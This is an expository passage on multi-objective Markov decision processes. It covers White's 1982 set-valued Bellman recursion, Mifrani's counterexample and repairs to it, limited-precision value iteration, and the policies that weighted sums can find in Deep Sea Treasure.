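For an agent that learns from trials, searching for many policies can require more trials as well as more computation. This may be why most early work on learning looked for a single policy. Roijers and colleagues found that the most commonly studied case was a weighted sum with known weights, the case that least needed special methods. Many researchers gave every objective the same weight. In most cases, the only change to the standard algorithm was to learn a separate value for each objective and combine the values when choosing an action.

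Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) ranked the objectives by priority and set a threshold for each one except the last. Their agent treats any value above a threshold as equal to the threshold, compares actions on the first objective and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. Suppose the operator puts pollution first, with a threshold of 5. Express counts as 3, while Green and Hybrid both count as 5, so the agent picks Hybrid because it saves more travel time than Green. Unlike a strict constraint, the rule still selects a policy if none reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 10, it would pick Green.

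The method can go wrong when rewards arrive before the final step. Suppose a two-day service must avoid 5 units of pollution and avoids all 5 on the first day. On the second day, a clean timetable would avoid 2 more units and a fast one would avoid none. An agent that considers only future rewards compares both numbers with the target of 5, finds them too low, and chooses the clean timetable, even though it has already met the target. Issabekov and Vamplew (2012) showed in experiments that the method can fail to find a suitable policy in such cases. Geibel (2006) had proposed two remedies that keep track of the rewards received so far. One adds them to the predicted future values when the agent chooses an action, but learning may not converge. The other includes them in the state, which leads to the right policy but slows learning.

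Mannor and Shimkin (2001, 2004) applied Blackwell's idea of controlling a long-run average to reinforcement learning. In their algorithm, the user specifies a target region for the average reward vector, and the agent learns several policies, each for a different weighted sum of the rewards. The agent follows one policy until the average leaves the region and the process returns to a chosen reference state. The agent then finds the direction from the current average to the nearest point in the region and switches to the policy that best matches that direction.

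Suppose Express and Green produce their vectors as daily averages, and the target is at least 5 on both objectives. After 80 days of Express and 20 of Green, the average is (7.2, 3.8). The nearest acceptable point is (7.2, 5), so the agent needs to avoid more pollution and switches to Green. The average meets the target when Express runs on 25% to 50% of days. The agent has to remember what it has received, like Ann in the fruit game, but this lets it reach the compromise within a single long run.

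Other researchers adapted dynamic programming more directly. Wiering and De Jong (2007) reduced the number of vectors that D. J. White's method stores by keeping only policies that take the same action each time they visit a state, for problems in which the result of each action is certain. Barrett and Narayanan (2008) kept only the vectors that are best for some set of weights. Roijers and colleagues note that this procedure closely resembles one for partially observable MDPs, the class of problem that C. C. White III and Kim used in 1980. Hiraoka, Yoshida and Mishima (2009) developed a similar method for agents that learn from experience.

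Surveys helped make D. J. White's paper a standard reference for this newer field. Roijers and colleagues say it extended Daellenbach and De Kluyver's work, and credit it with the result on policies that change over time. Hayes and colleagues, Mannor and Shimkin, Wiering and De Jong, and Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) also refer to its equations. Mifrani, who lists these references, calls the paper "seminal" but shows that the equations can fail under White's own assumptions.

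## What did White's 1982 paper show?

Douglas J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) is about an agent that has several objectives, discounts future rewards and never stops acting. White found that a stationary policy, which is enough for a single objective, may not be enough for several, because a policy that changes its actions over time can dominate a stationary one. White also proposed a replacement for the Bellman equation that works with sets of vectors.

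Mifrani restates White's assumptions for processes that run for a fixed number of steps without discounting. The number of states must be finite. A state may offer infinitely many actions, but they must form a compact set (roughly, a bounded set that includes its own limits). Rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the action. The conditions on actions always hold when there are finitely many of them. These conditions rule out cases where nothing is efficient. For example, if an operator could buy any amount of clean fuel below 100 litres but not 100, and more fuel were better on every objective, every purchase would be worse than a slightly larger one.

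Under these conditions, every achievable vector is either on the Pareto front or dominated by a vector that is. An algorithm can therefore discard any dominated vector and still keep one that is at least as good on every objective. The front here covers only deterministic Markov policies, the kind White considered.

### Why changing actions can beat repeating one

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example of White's that has only one state. The agent can take action A, which earns (3, 0), action B, which earns (0, 3), or action C, which earns (1, 1). Because the state never changes, a deterministic stationary policy has to repeat the same action forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the values are:

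| Policy | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 30 |
| Always C | 10 | 10 |
| A, B, A, B, … | 15.8 | 14.2 |

None of the three stationary policies dominates another, so a planner who considered only those would keep all three. But alternating between A and B is better on both objectives than always choosing C.

A and B each produce 3 units of reward per step, while C produces 2. A and B each give all 3 units to one objective, but alternating between them splits the reward between the objectives. Similarly, a transport operator might do better by running a fast service one day and a clean one the next than by running a mediocre compromise every day.

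Alternation doesn't share reward quite evenly between the objectives, because the agent takes A first and later rewards are discounted. Alternation is worth 3/(1 − γ²) on the first objective and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the second, while always choosing C is worth 1/(1 − γ) on each. Alternation dominates only if γ is at least 0.5, because below that it is worth less than always choosing C on the second objective. Roijers and colleagues give the condition as γ > 0.5, but equality is enough. At γ = 0.5, alternation gives (4, 2) and always choosing C gives (2, 2), so alternation is better on the first objective and equal on the second.

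Roijers and colleagues consider only alternation, but a short calculation shows that another schedule dominates always taking C at some lower discount factors. Taking A once and B forever after is worth (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)), which dominates always taking C for any γ from 1/3 to 2/3. At γ = 0.4, for example, it is worth (3, 2), compared with about (1.67, 1.67) for always taking C. Alternation is worth about (3.57, 1.43), so it does not dominate.

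Below γ = 1/3, no deterministic policy dominates always choosing C. If the agent starts with A, the second objective's reward is 0 on the first step and at most 3 on each later step. Its discounted return is then at most 3γ/(1 − γ), which is less than the 1/(1 − γ) from always choosing C. Starting with B limits the first objective in the same way, and starting with C only postpones the choice. This result holds only for deterministic policies, since choosing between A and B at random can dominate always choosing C at any discount factor.

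The result doesn't depend on discounting. Over two undiscounted steps, taking A then B gives (3, 3), while taking C twice gives (2, 2). In the long run, alternating A and B averages (1.5, 1.5) per step, while always taking C averages (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues note that White's argument applies to both settings as well as the discounted one.

This causes trouble for standard algorithms, which usually store values rather than policies. In each state, the agent takes the action with the best stored value, so it takes the same action every time it returns to that state and can't alternate between actions. To alternate, it would need values that depend on time as well as state. That is normal when the number of steps is fixed, because the planner computes separate values for each step anyway, but an infinite horizon would require infinitely many sets of values.

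Fairley and colleagues know of White's result but still consider only deterministic stationary policies in their study of spare components and repairs. They point out that a randomised stationary policy can match the values of a policy that changes over time, but that people may find randomised policies unintuitive, untrustworthy or hard to interpret. They also drop any deterministic policy that a randomised stationary policy dominates. The remaining policies are easy to explain, but this rule can remove every compromise. In the one-state example, it would leave only always A and always B, because always C is dominated by a randomised policy that is itself excluded.

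### A Bellman equation for sets of vectors

If the front can include policies that change over time, a planner can't find it by listing the stationary ones. In White's version of value iteration, the set Vₙ(s) stored for state s after n rounds should contain the undominated values of all policies that start there and run for n steps. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, by Mandow, Pérez-de-la-Cruz and Pozas, sets out a version of the procedure. For two objectives, it goes as follows:

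1. Start with the set {(0, 0)} for every state, since an agent with no steps left earns nothing.
2. For each action in state s, pick one vector from the current set of every state that the action might lead to. Do this in every possible way.
3. For each pick, average the vectors using the transition probabilities, multiply the result by γ and add the action's reward.
4. Pool the results for all the actions and discard those that another result dominates. The remaining vectors form the new set for s.

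Each further round repeats steps 2 to 4 for every state, using the sets from the round before. In symbols, the new set Vₙ(s) consists of the undominated vectors of the form

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summing over next states s′

for every action a and every choice of one vector v(s′) from each set Vₙ₋₁(s′). With one objective, this is ordinary value iteration.

The second step matters only if an action has several possible results. Suppose an action earns (1, 1) and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The current set for X is {(4, 0), (0, 4)} and the set for Y is {(2, 2)}. Averaging one vector from each set gives (3, 1) or (1, 3). Without discounting, adding the reward gives the candidates (4, 2) and (2, 4).

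The one-state example is simpler because every action leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the first round adds each reward to (0, 0), which gives (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of these dominates another, so all three stay. The second round puts a new action before each one. For instance, A followed by B is worth (3, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 3) = (3, 2.7).

| | then A | then B | then C |
|---|---|---|---|
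| A now | (5.7, 0) | (3, 2.7) | (3.9, 0.9) |
| B now | (2.7, 3) | (0, 5.7) | (0.9, 3.9) |
| C now | (3.7, 1) | (1, 3.7) | (1.9, 1.9) |

Only (1.9, 1.9) is dominated, by both (3, 2.7) and (2.7, 3), so the new set has eight vectors. After two rounds, the procedure has eliminated repeating C and kept both orders of A and B. It also keeps some plans that use C once, such as C followed by A, because no other two-step plan is at least as good on both objectives.

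The sets are correct here because each action's result is certain, but Mifrani showed that when results are uncertain, the sets can include vectors that no policy of White's kind achieves.

### From many steps to infinitely many

White's agent never stops, but n rounds of the procedure cover only n steps. Discounting limits how much the remaining steps can add. In the one-state example, the steps after the first 50 can add at most 0.9⁵⁰ × 30, or about 0.15, to either objective.

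Mandow and colleagues point out that one policy can dominate another over an infinite horizon without dominating it over any finite number of steps. For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the second objective, policy P earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while policy Q earns nothing at first and then 1/9 on every later step, so its discounted total is also exactly 1. Q earns slightly more than P on the first objective.

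After any finite number of steps, P still has a higher value than Q on the second objective, so the procedure keeps both policies. Over an infinite horizon, they tie on the second objective and Q dominates P. The sets therefore converge to the correct result only if the planner also checks for dominance in the limit, as one of White's theorems requires.

Feinstein and colleagues avoid taking this limit by proving an equation for the infinite horizon directly. They allow randomised Markov policies and keep every achievable value, including dominated ones. Each member of their set is a value function that gives one policy's values from every starting state. If an agent can follow any decision rule for one step and then any of these policies, the set of achievable value functions stays the same.

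This equation has several solutions, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation has only one. The empty set is a solution because it contains nothing to update. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the set of achievable value functions is the largest solution among sets of suitably bounded functions. They present their result as the first Bellman principle for multi-objective MDPs with an infinite horizon. White had proposed a recursion for deterministic policies in the same setting 44 years earlier, but it covered only the undominated values.

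### Why the sets grow

In the one-state example, the set grows from 1 vector to 3 and then 8. A third round produces 24 candidates, of which 18 survive. Growth doesn't slow much after that. Plans that use only A and B all have the same total across the two objectives, so none can dominate another. Plans that include C have a lower total, so they can't dominate the plans without C either. At γ = 0.9, different sequences of A and B always have different values, so at least 2ⁿ vectors survive after n rounds. After 50 rounds, that is more than a quadrillion vectors for a problem with one state and three actions.

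Mandow and colleagues prove that the number of vectors stays manageable if every run has at most d steps, rewards are whole numbers within fixed limits, each action always has the same result in a given state, and there is no discounting. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, there are at most R × d + 1 undominated vectors with two objectives, because the total on the first objective can take only that many values, and for each value only the vector with the best total on the second objective is undominated.

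They illustrate this with a chain of ten choices between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which allows 1,024 different plans. Without discounting, only the number of times the agent picks each option matters, so the plans produce just 11 different vectors. With γ = 0.5, the order matters too, because a reward is worth 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, depending on when it arrives. Each plan then gives a different sum, just as each string of binary digits gives a different number, and none of the 1,024 vectors is dominated.

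Uncertainty can have the same effect without discounting. If each action has a one-half chance of ending the run, each additional step halves a reward's expected contribution, because the run may end before the agent collects it. If a run can continue indefinitely, a problem with a few states can have infinitely many undominated vectors.

### Limiting the precision

Many of these vectors are nearly identical, and few people would care about the difference between (3.9, 0.9) and (3.7, 1). Mandow and colleagues therefore change one step of White's procedure. Their algorithm rounds every component to the nearest multiple of a chosen number ε before discarding dominated vectors.

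With ε = 1, the second round of the one-state example would turn both (3.9, 0.9) and (3.7, 1) into (4, 1), and both (3, 2.7) and (2.7, 3) into (3, 3). This would reduce the eight vectors to five: (6, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 6). With ε = 0.1, the bound that Mandow and colleagues prove allows at most 610 vectors after 20 rounds, while White's procedure would keep more than a million.

The 2021 journal version of their paper also limits the error. Rounding changes a component by at most ε/2. The next round multiplies that error by γ and adds a new one of at most ε/2, so after n rounds the error is no more than

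ε(1 − γⁿ) / (2(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the error stays below 0.5. A planner who wants it below 0.1 can choose ε = 0.02 and accept larger sets. Without discounting, old errors don't shrink, and the bound rises by ε/2 each round.

Mandow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine crosses a grid to reach treasure on the seabed. Each move costs 1 on the first objective, and the treasure counts towards the second. In the usual version the submarine always goes where the agent steers it. In theirs it can move only right or down, and when both moves are possible it takes the wrong one 20% of the time. The full grid has ten columns, and they also solved smaller versions with only the leftmost columns. The table gives the number of vectors found for the starting position:

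| Columns | No rounding | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 1,152 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 1,923 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | not solved | not solved | 491 | 108 |

The six-column version has only six undominated vectors when steering is reliable but 34,243 when it is unreliable, and finding the 34,243 took ten days. Mandow and colleagues limited the runs with rounding to 96 hours, and only those with ε of 0.02 or more solved the full grid in that time.

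The small sets were also good approximations. One measure of quality is the hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that a front dominates, down to a fixed reference point. For six columns, it was 252.6 without rounding and 253.0 with ε = 0.1. Rounding up can place a vector slightly beyond anything the agent can achieve, so the higher figure doesn't mean that rounding found better policies. A front can also have a high hypervolume despite large gaps, so Mandow and colleagues measured how far each front fell short of the best vectors from all the runs combined. With ε = 0.1, the 36 vectors fell short by at most 0.1 on either objective.

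The method did less well on grids where the agent could move in all four directions and return to cells it had left. On a five-by-five grid, only the run with the coarsest setting, ε = 1, finished within twelve hours, and it found 19 vectors. Rounding limits the size of each set, but the algorithm still has to combine the sets of all the cells an action might lead to. If four neighbouring cells had 74 vectors each, a single action would produce about 30 million combinations.

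Mandow and colleagues knew of no practical application of White's original algorithm to multi-objective MDPs in general, which did not surprise them, given how fast the sets grow. According to *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the R package now includes White's algorithm, with Mifrani's correction, for problems with a fixed number of steps.

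## Are White's equations correct?

White's equations are not correct in general. White claimed that the set recursion gives exactly the efficient value vectors of deterministic Markov policies, which choose an action based only on the current state and time. Mifrani found a small process that meets all of White's assumptions but for which the claim is false.

### A counterexample with two states

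The process has two states, s₁ and s₂, with the same two actions in each. The agent makes decisions at times 1, 2 and 3. At time 4 it collects a final reward of (1, 0) if it is in s₁ or (0, 1) if it is in s₂. Rewards add up without discounting.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | (11, −5) | 3/4 |
| s₁ | a₂ | (9, 5) | 1/2 |
| s₂ | a₁ | (5, 5) | 1/2 |
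| s₂ | a₂ | (5, −10) | 1/2 |

In s₁, the agent faces a trade-off between the objectives. In s₂, it should always take a₁, because a₂ is no better on any objective and earns 15 less on the second.

A deterministic Markov policy picks one of two actions in each of two states at each of three times, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such policies. Mifrani computed each policy's value from s₁ and found that only six value vectors are efficient, whereas the recursion gives 13.

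To see where the extra seven come from, start at time 3. Taking a₁ in s₁ is worth (11, −5) + ¾(1, 0) + ¼(0, 1) = (11.75, −4.75), and taking a₂ is worth (9.5, 5.5). Neither dominates the other, so the recursion keeps both. For s₂ it keeps only (5.5, 5.5). One step earlier, at time 2, it keeps six vectors:

| State at time 2 | Action at time 2 | Action at time 3 if in s₁ | Value from time 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
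| s₁ | a₁ | a₁ | (21.19, −7.19) |
| s₁ | a₁ | a₂ | (19.50, 0.50) |
| s₁ | a₂ | a₁ | (17.63, 5.38) |
| s₁ | a₂ | a₂ | (16.50, 10.50) |
| s₂ | a₁ | a₁ | (13.63, 5.38) |
| s₂ | a₁ | a₂ | (12.50, 10.50) |

A Markov policy can achieve any one of these. The trouble starts at time 1, when the recursion picks one vector for s₁ and one for s₂ and averages them. Suppose the agent takes a₁ at time 1, and the recursion picks the top vector in the table for s₁ and the bottom one for s₂. The result is

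(11, −5) + ¾(21.19, −7.19) + ¼(12.50, 10.50) = (30.0, −7.8)

To achieve this, the agent must take a₁ in s₁ at time 3 if it was in s₁ at time 2, but a₂ if it was in s₂. A deterministic Markov policy can't do that, because it chooses the action at time 3 from the present state alone, which is s₁ in both cases. Mifrani's search confirmed that none of the 64 policies has the value (30.0, −7.8).

The recursion forms 16 combinations at time 1. Each row of the next table is a plan for when the agent is in s₁ at time 2. Each column gives the first action and the action planned for s₁ at time 3 if the agent was in s₂ at time 2. An asterisk marks the combinations whose two plans give different actions for time 3.

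| Plan after s₁ | a₁ first; a₁ after s₂ | a₁ first; a₂ after s₂ | a₂ first; a₁ after s₂ | a₂ first; a₂ after s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, then a₁ | (30.3, −9.0) | (30.0, −7.8)* | (26.4, 4.1) | (25.8, 6.7)* |
| a₁, then a₂ | (29.0, −3.3)* | (28.8, −2.0) | (25.6, 7.9)* | (25.0, 10.5) |
| a₂, then a₁ | (27.6, 0.4) | (27.3, 1.7)* | (24.6, 10.4) | (24.1, 12.9)* |
| a₂, then a₂ | (26.8, 4.2)* | (26.5, 5.5) | (24.1, 12.9)* | (23.5, 15.5) |

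Removing (26.4, 4.1) and (24.6, 10.4), which other vectors dominate, and the duplicate of (24.1, 12.9) leaves 13 vectors. The six without an asterisk are the true efficient set. No deterministic Markov policy achieves any of the seven with an asterisk.

An operator who chose (30.0, −7.8) from the list would therefore not get those values by keeping the rest of the plan and choosing a single action for s₁ at time 3. The result would be either (30.3, −9.0) or (28.8, −2.0).

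### The gap in the proof

White works backwards in time, assuming that the sets for time t + 1 are correct and trying to show that the sets for time t are too. The recursion builds each candidate vector w from an action a and one vector vⱼ for each possible next state j. Each vⱼ has a policy πⱼ that achieves it, and White asserts that a single policy achieves w. The natural choice is to take action a and then follow πⱼ from whichever state j comes up. But the policies for two different next states may prescribe different actions in the same state at the same later time, and a Markov policy cannot follow both.

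Mifrani states the missing step as a condition, (P): every candidate that the recursion forms is the value of some policy. If (P) holds, White's theorem follows. Each efficient vector v is the value of some policy. From each next state, we can replace the rest of that policy with an efficient continuation that is at least as good. The result is a candidate, so by (P) some policy achieves it. Since v is efficient and the result is at least as good, the two must be equal, so v is a candidate and the recursion keeps it. A similar argument shows that the recursion keeps only efficient vectors.

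With a single reward, (P) always holds, because one policy is optimal from every state. The continuations π₁, π₂ and so on can then all be the same policy, so they never conflict. If two actions tie in value, the planner can pick either. With vector rewards, two actions can both be worth keeping even though their values differ, and different continuations may use different actions.

The recursion can also discard vectors it should keep. Suppose a transport operator plans on Monday, Tuesday is wet or dry with equal probability, and Wednesday's state is the same either way. The only decision is Wednesday's timetable, which can earn (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1). Each is efficient among deterministic Markov policies. But the recursion also includes the option of running the first timetable after a wet Tuesday and the second after a dry one, which averages (2, 2). This dominates (1, 1), so the recursion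 discards (1, 1) even though no deterministic Markov policy can achieve (2, 2), which requires a record of Tuesday's weather.

### When the equations do hold

The equations are correct if the process has at most three time steps. With three steps, the agent makes two decisions and then only collects a final reward. A Markov policy bases the second decision on the state the agent has just reached, so it can choose a separate continuation for each result of the first. A conflict can arise only with a third decision, because different paths can then lead to the same state. Mifrani's counterexample has three decisions, so it is as short as a counterexample can be.

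White's equations are also correct when each action can lead to only one next state, because the recursion then never combines continuations from different states. Mifrani checked this by changing the example so that a₁ always leads to s₁ and a₂ always leads to s₂. The recursion and a search of all 64 policies both gave (34, −15), (31, −4), (26, 5) and (23, 16). White's result that changing actions can beat repeating one still holds, since the one-state example behind it involves no uncertainty.

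When the results of actions are certain, the equations also work for some other definitions of "at least as good". Mifrani's main requirements are that the ranking is transitive and that adding the same vector to both sides, or multiplying both by the same nonnegative number, doesn't change it. Rankings defined by Furukawa's cones, such as the council's range of acceptable pollution prices, have these properties.

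The most general repair keeps the equations and changes the policies they describe. If the agent can remember the states it has visited, it can take a₁ or a₂ at time 3 depending on where it was at time 2. There are 2 possible histories at time 1, 4 at time 2 and 8 at time 3, so a policy consists of 14 choices between two actions, and there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 policies. Mifrani searched them all and found that their efficient set is exactly the 13 vectors that the recursion produces.

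Mifrani proves that this holds for any finite number of steps by writing the recursion with a separate set for every history, then showing that all histories ending in the same state have the same set, which gives back White's equations. So White's recursion correctly solves a problem with a larger class of policies than White had in mind. The agent doesn't have to remember past actions or rewards, and it needn't store the whole history if it keeps track of the vector it is currently aiming for. For example, an agent aiming for (30.0, −7.8) would aim next for (21.19, −7.19) if it reached s₁ and for (12.50, 10.50) if it reached s₂.

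This affects how to read later work that uses the recursion. In *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision*, the submarine sometimes moves the wrong way, so achieving some of the thousands of vectors found there may require the submarine to remember its route.

### Randomising instead of remembering

An agent with no memory can also achieve (30.0, −7.8) if it can choose actions at random. Under the policy with memory, the agent is in s₁ at both time 2 and time 3 with probability ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and then takes a₁. It goes through s₂ and back to s₁ with probability ¼ × ½ = 2/16, and then takes a₂. So it is in s₁ at time 3 with probability 11/16, and it takes a₁ in 9/11 of those cases.

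Now suppose the agent forgets where it has been and takes a₁ in s₁ at time 3 with probability 9/11. It still takes each action in each state at each time with the same probability as before, so its expected reward is the same. A direct check gives

9/11 × (30.3, −9.0) + 2/11 × (28.8, −2.0) = (30.0, −7.8)

This is an instance of a general formula that Mifrani and Noll use. If xₜ(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at time t, the matching Markov policy takes a with probability

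q(a | s) = xₜ(s, a) / Σ xₜ(s, a′), summing over all actions a′ in s

The formula works for the other six unattainable vectors too. But White's theorem still fails when randomised policies are allowed. An even mixture of (28.8, −2.0) and (26.5, 5.5) gives (27.6, 1.8), which dominates (27.6, 0.4), one of the 13 vectors in the recursion's list. Randomised policies dominate six of the 13. The recursion also leaves out nearly all the mixtures, so its list matches the efficient set only for deterministic policies with memory.

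### A method that avoids the problem

An operator may still want a list of efficient policies that need no memory. Because White's equations fail, Mifrani and Noll offer their linear-programming method for finding these policies. Its unknowns are the probabilities xₜ(s, a) and the probability of ending in each state. They satisfy balance equations like those for the discounted frequencies used for infinite horizons, with one equation for each state at each time. Mifrani and Noll prove that every nonnegative solution comes from a Markov policy, usually a randomised one, so the method can't produce a vector that no Markov policy achieves. For the counterexample, the program has 14 unknowns and 8 equations.

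The search begins by maximising one weighted sum with positive weights, which gives an efficient deterministic policy. It then moves to neighbouring policies, which differ only in the action for one state at one time. To test each neighbour, the algorithm solves a small linear program to find a direction in which some objective improves and none gets worse. If such a direction exists, the program is unbounded, so a bounded result means the neighbour is efficient. The algorithm adds efficient neighbours to its list and explores from each in turn.

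Mifrani and Noll call a deterministic policy efficient only if no randomised policy dominates it. White compared deterministic policies only with each other. In the counterexample, the stricter standard leaves five vectors instead of six, because the even mixture above dominates (27.6, 0.4). So the method finds policies that are easy to carry out, but it can omit some that White's theorem was meant to find.

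### What happens over an infinite horizon?

White's paper was mainly about processes that never end, while Mifrani's proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. The same limit appears in the title of Mifrani's doctoral dissertation, *Solution methods for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*. The R package also uses the corrected recursion only for finite horizons. For infinite horizons, it uses Wakuta's policy iteration, weighted sums and linear programming, according to *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*.

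However, the counterexample extends to an infinite horizon if we treat each combination of state and time as a separate state and, after time 4, send the agent to a final state where it earns nothing forever. Dividing each reward at time t by γᵗ⁻¹ cancels the effect of a discount factor γ. Deterministic Markov policies still have six efficient vectors from the starting state, and the recursion settles on 13 after four rounds.

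An infinite-horizon theorem that equates the recursion's limit with the efficient set of deterministic Markov policies is therefore false in general. Letting the agent remember past states should still fix the problem, because it can then follow a separate continuation from each next state however long the process lasts, but Mifrani does not prove this for infinite horizons.

### A Bellman equation for randomised policies

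The equation that Feinstein and colleagues proved in November 2026 avoids Mifrani's problem by keeping one policy's values from different states together. It states that their set 𝕍 of achievable value functions consists of all functions of the form

s ↦ Σ ϖ(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (C(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), summing over actions a and next states s′

where C is the cost vector, ϖ is any rule for choosing the first action, possibly at random, and V is any member of 𝕍. A single V supplies the continuation from every next state, so one policy achieves all the values that the equation combines.

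Their example with two states, A and B, shows why the values of different states must be tracked together. The agent can go left at a cost of (1, 0) or right at a cost of (0, 1), and its choice has no effect on which state comes next. With γ = 0.9, always going left costs (10, 0) from either state, and always going right costs (0, 10). A function with the value (10, 0) at A and (0, 10) at B combines values that are each achievable from their own state, but no single Markov policy achieves both. The agent would always have to go left if it started in A and right if it started in B, so its action in a given state would depend on where it started.

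Feinstein and colleagues also prove a version that keeps a separate set of vectors for each state, as White's recursion does, and allows this kind of mixing. This version is valid because they allow randomisation. If the next state is equally likely to be A or B, continuing with (10, 0) from A and (0, 10) from B has an expected cost of (5, 5), before discounting for the extra step. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has the same expected cost and needs no memory.

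The two-state example also shows why the equation has smaller solutions than 𝕍. The set of value functions of policies that eventually go left forever solves the equation, because adding a step at the start of such a policy gives another of the same kind. This set leaves out the value function of always going right. The full set 𝕍 is the greatest fixed point, the solution that contains all the others.

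To prove this, Feinstein and colleagues take any function v from a solution whose members all stay within a fixed bound M. By the equation, v is the cost of one step plus the discounted value of another member of the solution. That member can be expanded in the same way, and so on. After k steps, the remaining term is at most γᵏM in size, which shrinks to zero. So v is the value of the policy that follows the rules used at each step, and it belongs to the achievable set. The bound is necessary because without it other sets can solve the equation. In a process with one state, for instance, the set of all vectors is a solution, whether or not any policy achieves them.

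The results cover different problems:

| Work | Horizon | Policies | What the sets contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (1982) | Finite and infinite | Deterministic Markov | Undominated values; can be wrong when results are uncertain |
| Mifrani | Finite | Deterministic, with memory of past states | Undominated values |
| Mifrani and Noll | Finite | Deterministic Markov, compared with randomised ones | Efficient policies and their values |
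| Feinstein and colleagues | Infinite, discounted | Randomised Markov | All achievable values, including dominated ones |

Feinstein and colleagues do not cite White. White's equation doesn't anticipate theirs, because it can fail and concerns different policies. But fixed points had already been used in infinite-horizon problems with several objectives. *Vector maxima for infinite-horizon stationary Markov decision processes* (1998) studied deterministic stationary policies and made "fixed-point solution sets" central to finding the undominated ones. Feinstein and colleagues' 2026 equation for all the achievable values of randomised Markov policies appears to be new.

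## Which policies can a weighted sum find?

White's recursion and its corrected versions store a set of vectors for every state, and these sets can become enormous. A weighted sum avoids this by turning the problem back into an ordinary MDP with one reward per step. But it misses some efficient policies, because they are not optimal for any weights. How much this matters depends mostly on whether the agent may choose at random.

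### Back to one reward per step

Let w be a list of weights, one per objective, and let w · r be the weighted sum of a reward vector r. A user who values policies by a weighted sum wants the highest weighted sum of expected returns. Because the weights are fixed, it makes no difference whether one applies them at the end or at every step:

w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w · r₁ + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …]

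The right-hand side is the expected return of an ordinary agent whose reward at each step is the single number w · r. In the grid task Deep Sea Treasure, for example, a submarine trades treasure against time. With a weight of 0.2 on treasure and 0.8 on time, each move gives a reward of −0.8 and a treasure of 124 gives 24.8. If that treasure is 19 moves away and there is no discounting, the return is 24.8 − 15.2 = 9.6. Weighting the totals of 124 and −19 at the end gives the same number.

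Everything known about scalar MDPs now applies. In particular, Roijers and colleagues point out that for any weights, some deterministic stationary policy achieves the highest weighted sum. So White's alternating policy never scores higher than the better of the two policies it alternates between.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that a policy that maximizes a weighted sum is efficient if every weight is positive. But a weighted sum can miss other efficient policies.

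### The convex coverage set

A convex coverage set is a coverage set for weighted sums. For every choice of weights, it contains a policy with the highest weighted sum.

With two objectives, each deterministic policy can be plotted as a point on a graph with one objective on each axis, so that better policies lie further up and to the right. Points with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Finding the best policy is like holding a ruler at that slope beyond all the points and sliding it inwards until it touches one. Changing the weights tilts the ruler. A weighted sum can find any policy where the outer edge of the points bulges outwards, but it can't find one in a dent, because the ruler touches a point on one side of the dent first.

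Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight on one objective, as it was for Express and Green. The best score at each weight is on the highest line, so the best score is a convex function of the weight, made of straight pieces. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same result from the Bellman equation. The best policy changes at the corners of this function, and a policy is never the best choice if its line is below the highest one at every weight.

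Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" for all the policies that are best for some choice of weights, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning in geometry. If the agent may randomise, the hull can contain infinitely many policies that tie. A convex coverage set can leave out redundant ties and stay finite.

### Two treasures out of ten

In the original Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and can move in four directions. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the run ends when the submarine finds a treasure. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count 60 cells the submarine can reach and prove that bumping into a wall or running out of time is always a dominated choice. This leaves the shortest route to each of the ten treasures. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement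 Learning* (2023) lists the treasures' usual values.

| Treasure | Moves needed | Treasure on a straight line from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 |

None of the ten outcomes dominates another, since a larger treasure always takes longer to reach. But a weighted sum can select only the first and the last.

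Let w be the weight on treasure and 1 − w the weight on time. The nearest treasure scores w − (1 − w), and the deepest scores 124w − 19(1 − w). They tie when 123w = 18(1 − w), which gives w = 18/141, or about 0.128. Below that weight the nearest treasure scores higher, and above it the deepest does. At the tie, both score −0.74, and the next best, the treasure of 2, scores −2.36. The submarine should therefore go all the way down if each move counts as a loss of less than about 6.8 units of treasure, and otherwise take the nearest treasure.

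No other weight selects any of the eight treasures between the two extremes. Each is worth less than the point on the straight line between the extremes that takes the same number of moves. At any weight, a point on that line scores no more than the better extreme, so the treasure scores lower still if its value has any weight. If treasure value has no weight, the nearest treasure scores highest because it takes the fewest moves.

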